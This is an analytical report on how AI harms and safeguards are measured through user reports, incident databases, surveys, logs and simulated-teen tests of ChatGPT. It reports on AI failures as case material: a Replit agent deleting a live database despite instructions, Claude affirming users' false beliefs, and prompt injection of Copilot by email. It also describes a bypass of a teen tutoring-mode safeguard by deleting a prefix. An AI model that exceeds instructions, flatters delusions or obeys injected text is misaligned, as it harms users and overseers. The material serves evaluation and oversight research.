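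## What do user reports and incident counts reveal and miss?

User reports and incident databases can reveal failures that graders and replayed conversations miss. Someone who loses money or data because of an AI system can describe a failure that no researcher had thought of, and one well-documented report is enough to show that the failure can happen. Estimating how often it happens is much harder, because most harms are never reported.

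### From a harm to a published report

Several things have to happen before a harmful answer appears in a count. Someone has to recognise it as harmful and take the trouble to report it, and whoever receives the report has to accept and publish it:

**published reports = harmful answers × share recognised × share of those reported × share of those accepted**

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 harmful answers in a month. Users recognise 40% of them and report 5% of the ones they recognise, and the company accepts half of the reports. It then publishes a count of 100, or 1% of the harmful answers. The table shows what happens if the company adds an easier report button that raises the share of recognised answers reported from 5% to 10%.

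| Situation | Harmful answers | Recognised | Reported | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Harm halves, new button | 5,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Harm unchanged, new button | 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 200 |

If a company improves its report button so that users report twice as much of the harm they encounter, its published count doubles and it looks twice as dangerous, even though the harm hasn't changed. If it also halves the harm, the count stays the same. As with the flag-count formula, the count depends on several unknowns. The company does know how many reports it received and how many it accepted, so it could easily publish both.

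Outsiders can run limited tests of how a company handles reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes one from September 2025. Researchers at this campaign group filed 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers from the account of a 13-year-old user. Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied to one, without saying which. It may have acted on others without replying, so the test doesn't measure the share of reports it accepts. But people who never get an answer have less reason to report the next problem.

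### Who reports, and who doesn't

A fraudster who gets a working phishing email from a chatbot won't report it. The victims might, but they usually can't tell that a model wrote the email. User reports are therefore nearly useless for counting successful misuse. They work better for accidents and faults that annoy people.

Children may not realise that an answer is harmful, may not find the report form, or may worry that their parents will read the conversation. People who speak less widely supported languages may find the form only in English, and their reports may go to reviewers who can't read the conversation. Safeguards can also work worst for these same groups. If Swahili speakers got twice as many harmful answers per conversation as English speakers but were only a fifth as likely to report each one, they would file 40% as many reports per conversation, and Swahili would look safer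 than English.

Other people are happy with a harmful answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, replaces the user's moral judgement or takes over a personal decision. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that secret agents were following them, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

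To find out whether users minded, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. **Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall.** The pattern was consistent across subject areas, which suggests it isn't just that people who ask for personal advice rate more generously than programmers.

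Ratings were again above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were far below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. A thumbs down can therefore reveal a harm that the user has recognised, but a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy without recognising the harm may well give a high rating.

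This is good evidence against using ratings to measure this kind of harm. A safeguard that made Claude challenge false beliefs more often might protect users but lower Claude's ratings. The evidence is weaker on what people would prefer if they had a choice, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

Ratings are also a poor guide to trends. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people have fewer basic faults to complain about as models improve. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and improvements remove 500 of the other ratings, the risky share doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same.

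Even researchers with access to the logs depend partly on what users choose to tell the model. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of the December conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never tell Claude.

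### How much goes unreported in medicine

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have measured how much those reports miss. They search intensively for side effects in a hospital or general practice, then check how many reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

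Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for this, because the share of missing cases varies too much between studies. If 94% of cases are missing, each report represents about 17 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98% missing, or about six to 50 cases per report. With 100 reports, the true number could be about 560 or 5,000.

Even in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national system. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had submitted reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A multiplier for estimating total cases from reported ones could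 therefore be badly wrong outside the setting it came from, and there is even less reason to apply a medical multiplier to chatbots, whose users are rarely trained to spot harm.

Reports miss harms that people don't recognise, as well as harms they recognise but don't report. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 health professionals said they had never reported a side effect, and 43 of them indicated that they had never noticed one. Survey answers have their own weaknesses, but these suggest that a simpler form would have done little to get most of this group to report.

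AI developers can use a method from drug safety to measure what share of harmful answers users report. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared voluntary reports of side effects per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of side effects per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. A developer could do the same with conversations. If reviewers of a random sample find 10 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations, and users report 0.1 per 10,000, then users report 1% of harmful answers. The developer would need a separate figure for each language, age group and product, and new figures whenever it changed the report button.

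### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect public reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD runs a monitor that clusters news articles, and MIT runs a tracker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares these with its own collection, which covers AI agents.

| Collection | What one entry is | Main difficulty with counting entries |
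|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, linked to public reports | Unpublicised incidents are missing |
| OECD monitor | An incident or a hazard, from clustered news | Hazards may not have harmed anyone |
| MIT tracker | An AI Incident Database record with new labels | Shares the first database's gaps |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability | Most entries describe no actual harm |

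The MIT tracker reuses the AI Incident Database's records, so a similar trend in both doesn't confirm that the trend is real. Incident databases are also among the registry's 17 kinds of source.

Duplicates can inflate an incident count. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records; without merging, their total would have been 24% higher. Merging makes the number of events more accurate, but it gives a small event the same weight as a huge one. For example, the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* is a single entry, although its AI-generated summary puts the number of images at about three million. A simple count would give it the same weight as an entry about one company's deleted database.

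An "incident" may also be a researcher's test. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The month before, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have suffered harm. The registry contains both and labels them differently:

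| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. That share depends mainly on how many demonstrations and vulnerabilities people publish. Among records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, the share is 24%, or 31% without the entries from one security research site.

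Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't support risk scores or rankings of vendors because nobody knows how many agents each vendor has in use. Suppose one vendor has 20 records from 100 million agent runs, and another has five from one million. The second vendor has a quarter as many records but 25 times as many per run. Vendors with well-organised disclosure programmes also become more visible, so a ranking by number of records could penalise them for being open.

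Safeguards are especially hard to judge from such a collection. A filter that stops 99 attacks and misses one will probably appear in the registry only for the attack it missed. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed.

Press attention also distorts incident counts. If journalists cover 2% of chatbot failures one year and 6% the next because of a famous lawsuit, a database built on news will record three times as many failures even if the actual number hasn't changed. Coverage may later fall because editors tire of the subject. The Agent Incident Registry relies less on news, but its compilers searched in English, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Even in aviation, which has much more experience with voluntary safety reports, NASA warns that its reports can't establish the total number of incidents or a stable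 trend.

Incident records are better at showing what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their incident registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of these cases covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, so developers learn nothing from the benchmark about that kind of failure. The registry has 92 such failures, including agents that ran destructive commands, and 87 of them caused real harm.

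### Child-safety reports

US providers also report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The table combines figures from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* for 2024, OpenAI's own report for 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for 2026. The last column is calculated from these figures.

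| Period | OpenAI's reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

In the first year, reports rose 79-fold but content only 23-fold, so part of the jump in reports came from filings that each contained less. OpenAI explains that it may report the same user or the same image more than once, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. More users, more abuse and better detection would all raise the totals too. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need further figures:

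| Explanation | What else we would expect |
|---|---|
| More users | Reports per user stay the same |
| More abuse | An unchanged detector flags a larger share of uploads |
| Better detection | The old detector flags the same share, and the new one finds additional cases |
| Repeated filings | Reports rise faster than the number of different users or images |

OpenAI's 2025 report gives only the two totals. These don't show whether its safeguards improved or allow a comparison with competitors. OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but the companies have different users, products and detectors.

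People can badly misread a count of reports. NCMEC received 485,000 reports linked to generative AI in the first half of 2025, and Amazon filed 380,000 of them. None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon had scanned its training data and reported matches with known abuse images, and it had set the matching threshold so loosely that many of the matches were false. *The New York Times* presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

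The reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and companies used it for very different things. It took half a year for Bloomberg journalists to uncover the misunderstanding. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending reports with almost no detail and NCMEC for the ambiguous form. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make the reports useful (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

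In *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC now breaks down the more than 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025. They include 1.1 million from Amazon that investigators couldn't act on. Just over 7,000, or about 0.5% of the total, involved users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material. Another 30,000 involved users who tried to generate it from images and text prompts, and 133,000 contained too little information to determine how AI was used.

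We can't conclude from the 30,000 attempts and 7,000 other cases that safeguards stop most attempts, because the 7,000 include people who merely possessed such material, and companies can't report successful attempts they failed to detect. Nobody files a report when someone generates these images with a private copy of an open-weight model.

### What would mandatory reporting repair?

When companies report voluntarily, the most cooperative ones are overrepresented. Stein and colleagues call this a selection bias and argue that a legal duty to report ensures broader compliance. The EU's AI Act includes such a duty for serious incidents.

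Reports can rise sharply when the law requires them. The US REPORT Act of 2024 required online platforms to report child sex trafficking, as they already had to do for abuse images. According to NCMEC, platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. If the amount of trafficking stayed the same and the new reports were accurate, platforms in 2023 reported only about 8% of the cases they would report now. NCMEC considers the new figure more realistic, though some of the increase may come from more trafficking or from companies reporting doubtful cases to be safe.

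People can't report a harm they haven't recognised, even if the law requires reporting. In the chatbot example, if a law raised the share of recognised harmful answers that get reported from 5% to 100%, the published count would rise from 100 to 2,000. Users would still fail to recognise 6,000 of the 10,000 harmful answers. Health professionals also fail to report many side effects, even in countries where the law requires it.

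A duty to report can also produce useless reports. Amazon sent its 1.1 million reports when US providers already had to report abuse material. Regulators could reduce this problem with a more detailed form that asks whether anyone suffered harm, which safeguards were on, how the company found the case and whether it has reported the case before.

Calculating incident rates would still require data on how much people use each system. Stein and colleagues want governments to link incident reports to this data, and a law could require companies to submit both for the same period. A regulator could then compare companies by incidents per million conversations, provided they detect incidents equally well. The reports would not cover self-hosted models, and the people who run those models may be the ones causing the harm.

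## How far can surveys and memory be trusted?

Surveys can reach people who suffered a harm and never reported it, because researchers contact them directly. They can also cover several companies' products, which no developer's logs do. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about half of US adults reported using chatbots; 44% said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot. The shares for all seven products Pew asked about add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user uses more than two of them. If ChatGPT refuses a request and the user tries Gemini, OpenAI can't see what happens next, but the user can describe it in a survey.

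Surveys are also useful for studying safeguards that people have to switch on. A developer can count the accounts with parental controls turned on, but it has to ask parents whether they have heard of the controls and why some turned them off.

### What goes wrong in an answer

Recall bias arises because people remember some events better than others, or misdate them. These errors can work in opposite directions. Suppose 2% of users get a harmful answer each week, and a survey asks about the past seven days. If respondents also count harmful answers from the week before, the estimate rises to nearly 4%. If half of the people who got those answers have forgotten them, the two errors happen to cancel and the estimate falls back to about 2%.

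Non-response can distort results just as much. Suppose 5% of users had a bad experience, and 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 10% of other users. If 10,000 people are invited, 100 with a bad experience and 950 without one respond. The survey estimate is then 9.5% instead of 5%, and inviting more people would not correct the error.

Some respondents pay no attention to the questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked participants at the end of a survey whether they had used AI to fill it in. On Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, nobody said yes. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 38.8% did, and the researchers suspect that some of them were choosing options at random. Random answers distort estimates of rare harms the most. If 1% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, about half of them will say yes, which adds about 0.5 percentage points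 to the estimate. That is more than three times OpenAI's estimate of the share of users with explicit signs of suicidal intent, which was 0.15%.

### Safeguards that nobody notices

People at least experience most harms. Many safeguards leave no visible sign, and others look alike to the user.

| What happened | What the user sees | What the user may tell a survey |
|---|---|---|
| A filter checked a request and let it pass | Nothing unusual | There is no filter |
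| Monitoring flagged the conversation for later review | Nothing unusual | Nobody monitors my chats |
| The model refused because of its training | A refusal | A filter blocked me |
| A filter stopped the reply | A refusal or an error message | The model refused, or it crashed |
| The server failed | An error message or half a reply | A filter blocked me |

A survey can't measure the reach of a silent filter. If the filter is on for every user and 20% of them say their chatbot has one, the 20% measures awareness. Users also can't judge how well the filter works, since someone who never received dangerous advice can't know whether a filter prevented it.

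Questions about blocked requests can mislead too. Suppose 100 respondents say a filter blocked them last month, but only 20 were blocked by a filter. For another 50, the model refused as it was trained to, and the other 30 had a server fault. If the company repairs its servers, the number of people reporting a block falls to 70, and it looks as though the company has loosened its filter.

Researchers get better answers when they ask people what they saw and did. Most users can say whether a chatbot declined to answer and whether they then got the answer somewhere else. The second question can help measure displacement, though people with criminal aims are unlikely to answer it honestly.

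### Self-reports compared with logs

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies, mostly of phones and social media, that recorded both what people said about their media use and what software logged. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so people's answers account for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

Group averages were not much better. The average answer was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. Groups overstated their use in 23 comparisons and understated it in another 23, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. Parry and colleagues also cite evidence that the size of the error varies with how much people use a device and with their well-being. A survey that compares distressed chatbot users with others could therefore show a difference in use when the groups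 differ only in how accurately they remember it. Logs also have faults, such as counting background activity as use, but Parry and colleagues still consider them more reliable.

A 2025 experiment at Middlebury College in the United States made the same comparison for ChatGPT. Researchers gave students accounts to use while they studied a topic and wrote an essay, and about a week later asked them what they had used AI for. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares their answers with the account logs.

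| Use of ChatGPT | Students who reported it | Students whose logs showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

The students under-reported all three uses, but under-reported drafting and editing by a larger proportion. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this difference, but embarrassment might, even though the students had permission. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) warns that students may under-report uses they consider improper. However, a language model classified the logs, so some of the gap may come from its mistakes.

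*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of a behaviour that people have more reason to hide, using AI to complete studies on Prolific. Of the workers asked directly, 11.3% said they had done so at least once. Others took part in a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true but not which ones. Only some lists include the sensitive statement. If including it raises the average count from 1.50 to 1.64, about 14% of people must have counted it. The actual estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answer, so the study found no clear sign that people were hiding their use.

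The logs, however, showed that 68.4% of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories had used it on at least one study. The donors were different people from the survey respondents and heavier users on average, but about 63% of the respondents also used ChatGPT weekly. If those respondents behaved like the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, about four times as many as said they had.

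That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The donors had made about 1,750 submissions each, and a classifier decided which ones involved AI. If a tenth of its 7,100 flags were wrong, the 710 mistakes among 408 people would be enough to put some honest workers in the 68.4%. The list experiment can't settle the matter, because it gives people a reason to be honest but doesn't help them remember.

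Sehgal and colleagues also found AI assistance in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most of these workers had used AI or that almost none of their work involved it.

### Meta's two measures of bullying

The same difference between counting people and counting events is behind a dispute about Instagram. In 2021, its owner, Meta, surveyed users (about 238,000, according to The Record) about their experiences over the previous seven days. At a US Senate hearing in 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Meta put bullying and harassment at 0.08% of content while its executives knew that 11% of users aged 13 to 15 faced bullying every week. He accused the company of hiding the risk.

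Both figures could be accurate. Suppose 0.08% of posts and comments are bullying, spread evenly. A teenager who sees 150 posts and comments a week then has an 11% chance of seeing at least one case of bullying, and a teenager who sees 1,000 has a 55% chance. This shows how a tiny share of content can affect a large share of people, but it doesn't prove that Meta's figures agree, because the survey asked teenagers whether they had been bullied, not whether they had seen bullying.

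| | Share of content | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Posts and comments | People |
| Who decides what is bullying | The company, under its rules | The person affected |
| What it leaves out | Harm that breaks no rule or leaves no post | Events people forget or won't mention |

The definitions differ as well. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, reproduces the survey questions in a submission to the regulator Ofcom. They include whether anyone had insulted or disrespected the user or left them out. An insult may not break any rule, and being left out of a group chat produces no post for a reviewer to find. Fortune (2023) reports that Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked on Instagram as a consultant, wants Meta to deal with such experiences even if they don't clearly violate its policies.

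In another result of the survey, which became public in 2026, nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. According to Shepparton News, a Meta spokesperson replied that the figure came from a survey of users' experiences, not a review of posts. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, as calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition.

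The spokesperson's description is correct but doesn't make the figure wrong. A reviewer can decide whether a picture shows nudity, but only the user knows whether it was unwanted. Mosseri's criticism has more support from Parry and colleagues' results, but those are about how much people use their phones. A 14-year-old probably remembers a sexual advance from last week better than how many minutes they spent scrolling. The survey figures still need care, because Bejar's written testimony (2023) cites initial data in which as many as 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been targets of bullying, about twice the figure Blumenthal used.

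Bejar's testimony also shows how little of this reaches a company through reports. In surveys, 51% of Instagram users said they'd had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of them reported the content, and 2% of those reports led to its removal, which is two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience.

An AI developer could run a weekly user survey and also estimate the share of harmful replies from random samples of conversations. If that share halved but the share of users reporting bad experiences stayed the same, the developer could reasonably suspect that its rules miss what bothers people.

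### How wording changes the answer

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until October 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and by then about 10% said yes. In November it changed the wording to cover any business function, and the share rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026.

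Many businesses already used AI for marketing or administration, but the old survey question left those uses out, so the share of businesses reporting AI use jumped when the wording changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share stayed between 17% and 20% over the following months. The new wording therefore changed the result far more than half a year of real adoption did.

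Even the new figure may be low. The St. Louis Fed had projected from the pattern in European countries that about 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. The main European survey asks about each of eight AI technologies, and the Fed suggests that a list reminds people of uses that a general question misses. Extra Census surveys with more detailed questions also found higher rates.

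A question about safeguards would have the same problem. "Do you monitor your AI systems?" could mean storing logs, running automatic checks or having staff read alerts, and a company that only stores logs could truthfully say yes. Researchers who change a survey's wording should keep giving the old question to a random half of respondents for a few months, so that they can tell whether a change in the answers comes from the safeguards or the new wording.

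### Asking managers what they monitor

Some surveys ask managers how many of their organisation's AI systems are monitored. Managers know things that users don't, such as which filters the company bought and who receives the alerts. But they can only count the systems they know about. If a manager lists 20 systems and says 18 are monitored, the reported share is 90%. If employees also use 10 unmonitored systems that the manager doesn't know about, the true share is 60%.

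In US surveys, 35% to 40% of workers said they used AI at work, but in the Census survey only 5% to 7% of firms said they used it. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of that gap to the wording of the firm survey, so the gap does not prove hidden use. Hidden use may still be common, but a company would have to look for it in software purchases or network records.

Here too, the result depends on what is counted. In the Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI, but the figure was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The share of firms that monitor their AI use can also differ greatly from the share of requests that are monitored, as with cloud customers' filter settings.

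Managers also have reasons to give a reassuring answer, especially if a regulator or customer will see it. Such answers are closer to statements of policy than to measurements of how far safeguards reach.

Researchers can make survey answers easier to check by asking for a list of systems, the share of requests each one handles, and the date someone last acted on an alert. They can then inspect a few systems chosen at random.

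### Better ways to ask

Shorter recall periods leave less time for forgetting, but they also capture fewer events. If 1% of users have a bad experience in a month, a survey of 2,000 people about the past month should find about 20 of them. A survey about the past day would probably find one or none. Developers can use short periods for common events such as refusals, but need much larger samples for rare harms.

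In a diary study, the same people answer every day, so each answer covers a short period and the reported events can be added up across days. *From Perception to Action* (2026) combined daily questions with automatic records of chatbot use, though only for 11 people over five days. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* also used daily surveys but still lists recall bias and socially desirable answers among its limitations. Keeping a diary may also make people more careful about what they ask a chatbot.

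Developers can avoid most of the memory problem by asking during use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) offered users a short pop-up survey and linked the answers to their accounts. A developer could do the same just after a filter block, a refusal or a server fault, and ask users what they think happened. It should also survey users after a random selection of ordinary replies, or it will learn nothing about harms that the safeguards missed.

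Linking survey answers to logs shows how wrong the answers are. Suppose 1,000 users agree to have their answers linked, and the logs show that a filter blocked 400 of them last month. Of those 400, 120 say a filter blocked them, and so do 60 of the other 600. The survey would put the share of users blocked at 18%, when it was actually 40%. The question has a sensitivity of 30% (120 of 400) and a specificity of 90% (540 of 600).

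A researcher could use these error rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction to adjust survey results for a product whose logs are closed. If 14% of its users say a filter blocked them, the corrected share is 20%. If 18% say so, the corrected share is 40%, so a four-point difference in the survey becomes 20 points after correction. The method also assumes that users of both products misremember at the same rates.

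Outside researchers can ask users to donate their own records. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law, donated them and answered a survey. People who agree to donate may differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users who donated their chats with Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers adjusted statistically for such differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured, and users with a conversation to hide can decline to donate.

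## What can tests with simulated users establish?

Researchers can play the user, which avoids relying on real users' memories or their willingness to share their chats. They open an account as a particular kind of person, such as a 13-year-old with a linked parent account, send messages that person might write, and record what the product does. Campaign groups and government auditors use this method, and Reuters reporters have sent test requests to the chatbot Grok.

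Testers know who their simulated users are supposed to be. If they write a message about self-harm for a character in crisis, they can decide beforehand what the right response would be, whereas a reviewer who finds such a message in logs has to guess whether it came from a teenager in danger or a novelist. Testers can also check parts of the product that never appear in the chat, such as the email a parent should receive.

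Common Sense Media is a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how researchers at its Youth AI Safety Institute test chatbots by playing teenagers who may be curious, vulnerable or provocative. They often send the same prompt several times because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. Where possible, they use accounts registered to teenagers. A test through the API would miss any protections that a chatbot's developer adds only to those accounts.

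### Possible failures and frequent ones

Like a single user report, one bad reply in a test shows only that a failure can happen. The share of bad replies in a test isn't the failure rate in real use either, because testers choose the prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of plain questions about drugs and to 60% of questions disguised to get around its safeguards. A test with equal numbers of each would have a failure rate of 31%. If only 1% of real users' questions are disguised, the rate in real use is about 2.6%.

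The choice of prompts matters much less for a control that works the same way every time. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) examines the protections OpenAI announced in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. One of them lets parents set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The app does this by adding a short prefix to each message. Testers deleted the prefix, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Any teenager who tries this will probably get the same result, though the test can't measure how many will try.

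Outside Study Hours, ChatGPT is supposed to detect when a teenager is trying to skip the work and suggest the tutoring mode. It made the suggestion in 91% of 80 test runs, but completed the assignment in all of them. If OpenAI measured only how often the suggestion appeared, the safeguard would look successful.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each round. OpenAI introduced the new mode gradually, so the testers confirmed that their accounts had it before they began the second round.

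The best-known result comes from a much smaller set of 390 different mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. The table shows what ChatGPT's responses to those 201 contained.

| Response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
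| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Referrals to crisis lines fell from about 66 responses to 46. If the prompts were independent, a ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about nine points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But many prompts belonged to longer conversations, so the real margin is wider. The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. Advice to talk to an adult became more common, and the institute's clinical reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT said after the launch to be sound.

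The average also combines large changes in opposite directions. The share of responses that named a crisis line fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance-use prompts. The overall share depends on how many prompts the testers wrote about each topic. With two substance-use prompts for every depression prompt, and no other topics, the overall share would have risen from 24% to 40%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which mix is closest to what teenagers write.

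All 201 prompts called for a referral, so they can't measure specificity. The psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. Common Sense Media points out that teenagers who see too many needless referrals may stop reading them.

The institute did not measure how well its scorers agreed with one another. This matters little when judging whether a response names a crisis line, which anyone can check, but more when judging whether ChatGPT talks like a friend. The institute also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new mode may not have caused the decline.

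Conversation length can also change the results. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), chatbots often responded appropriately to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges but did much worse in long conversations. A tester who sends only single messages could therefore overestimate how well a product handles long conversations.

### Why did new accounts trigger no alerts?

OpenAI promises to notify parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. To find out what triggers a notification, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. Testers played teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour, making explicit disclosures in every conversation. None of these parent accounts received an alert. The only alerts came from two other accounts, which Common Sense Media had used for its larger set of tests.

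| Accounts | Plan | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Free | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 0 |
| One account before the launch | Paid | 541 | 2 |
| One account after the launch | Paid | 251 | 2 |

Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two alerts after the launch each came within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is.

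OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson said in an NPR report, KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, that linking takes several hours to activate and the researchers hadn't waited long enough. OpenAI told the institute that the delay was about three hours and added this to its help pages. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts were past the activation period and still produced no alert.

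The delay therefore can't explain every missing alert, but it does reduce the number of valid accounts. If alerts went out for 39% of such accounts, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none on six accounts. With 12 valid accounts, an alert rate of 22% would give the same chance. The test is good evidence that alerts are unreliable for new accounts, but it can't show that they never work.

The evidence that account history is the reason is weaker. The two accounts that produced alerts were also on a paid plan and received far more prompts. They averaged one alert for every 198 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. If the new accounts received 240 such prompts between them, and each prompt had the same 1-in-198 chance of triggering an alert regardless of account history, there would be a 30% chance of no alerts. The 1-in-198 rate may understate the chance per prompt, because ChatGPT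 sent no repeat alerts after the launch even when the conversations continued.

Testing after the launch began on 25 August, and the institute says its self-harm alert came on 28 August. Unless testers had used that account earlier, a few days of account history were enough to trigger it. The eating-disorder alert came from a test on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched that type of alert on. A tester in late August would not have found it, and parents would not have had that protection then.

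Each possible explanation leaves a different group of teenagers without protection, and testers could check each one separately.

| Possible reason for no alert | Teenagers without protection | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Linking takes about three hours | Those whose parents have just linked an account | Repeat the conversations on accounts linked for a day |
| Alerts need earlier sensitive conversations | Anyone who discloses a crisis for the first time | Use accounts with months of homework and nothing else |
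| Any one disclosure rarely triggers an alert | Most linked teenagers | Send hundreds of prompts from new accounts |
| Free accounts get fewer alerts | Those on the free plan | Run the same conversations on both plans |

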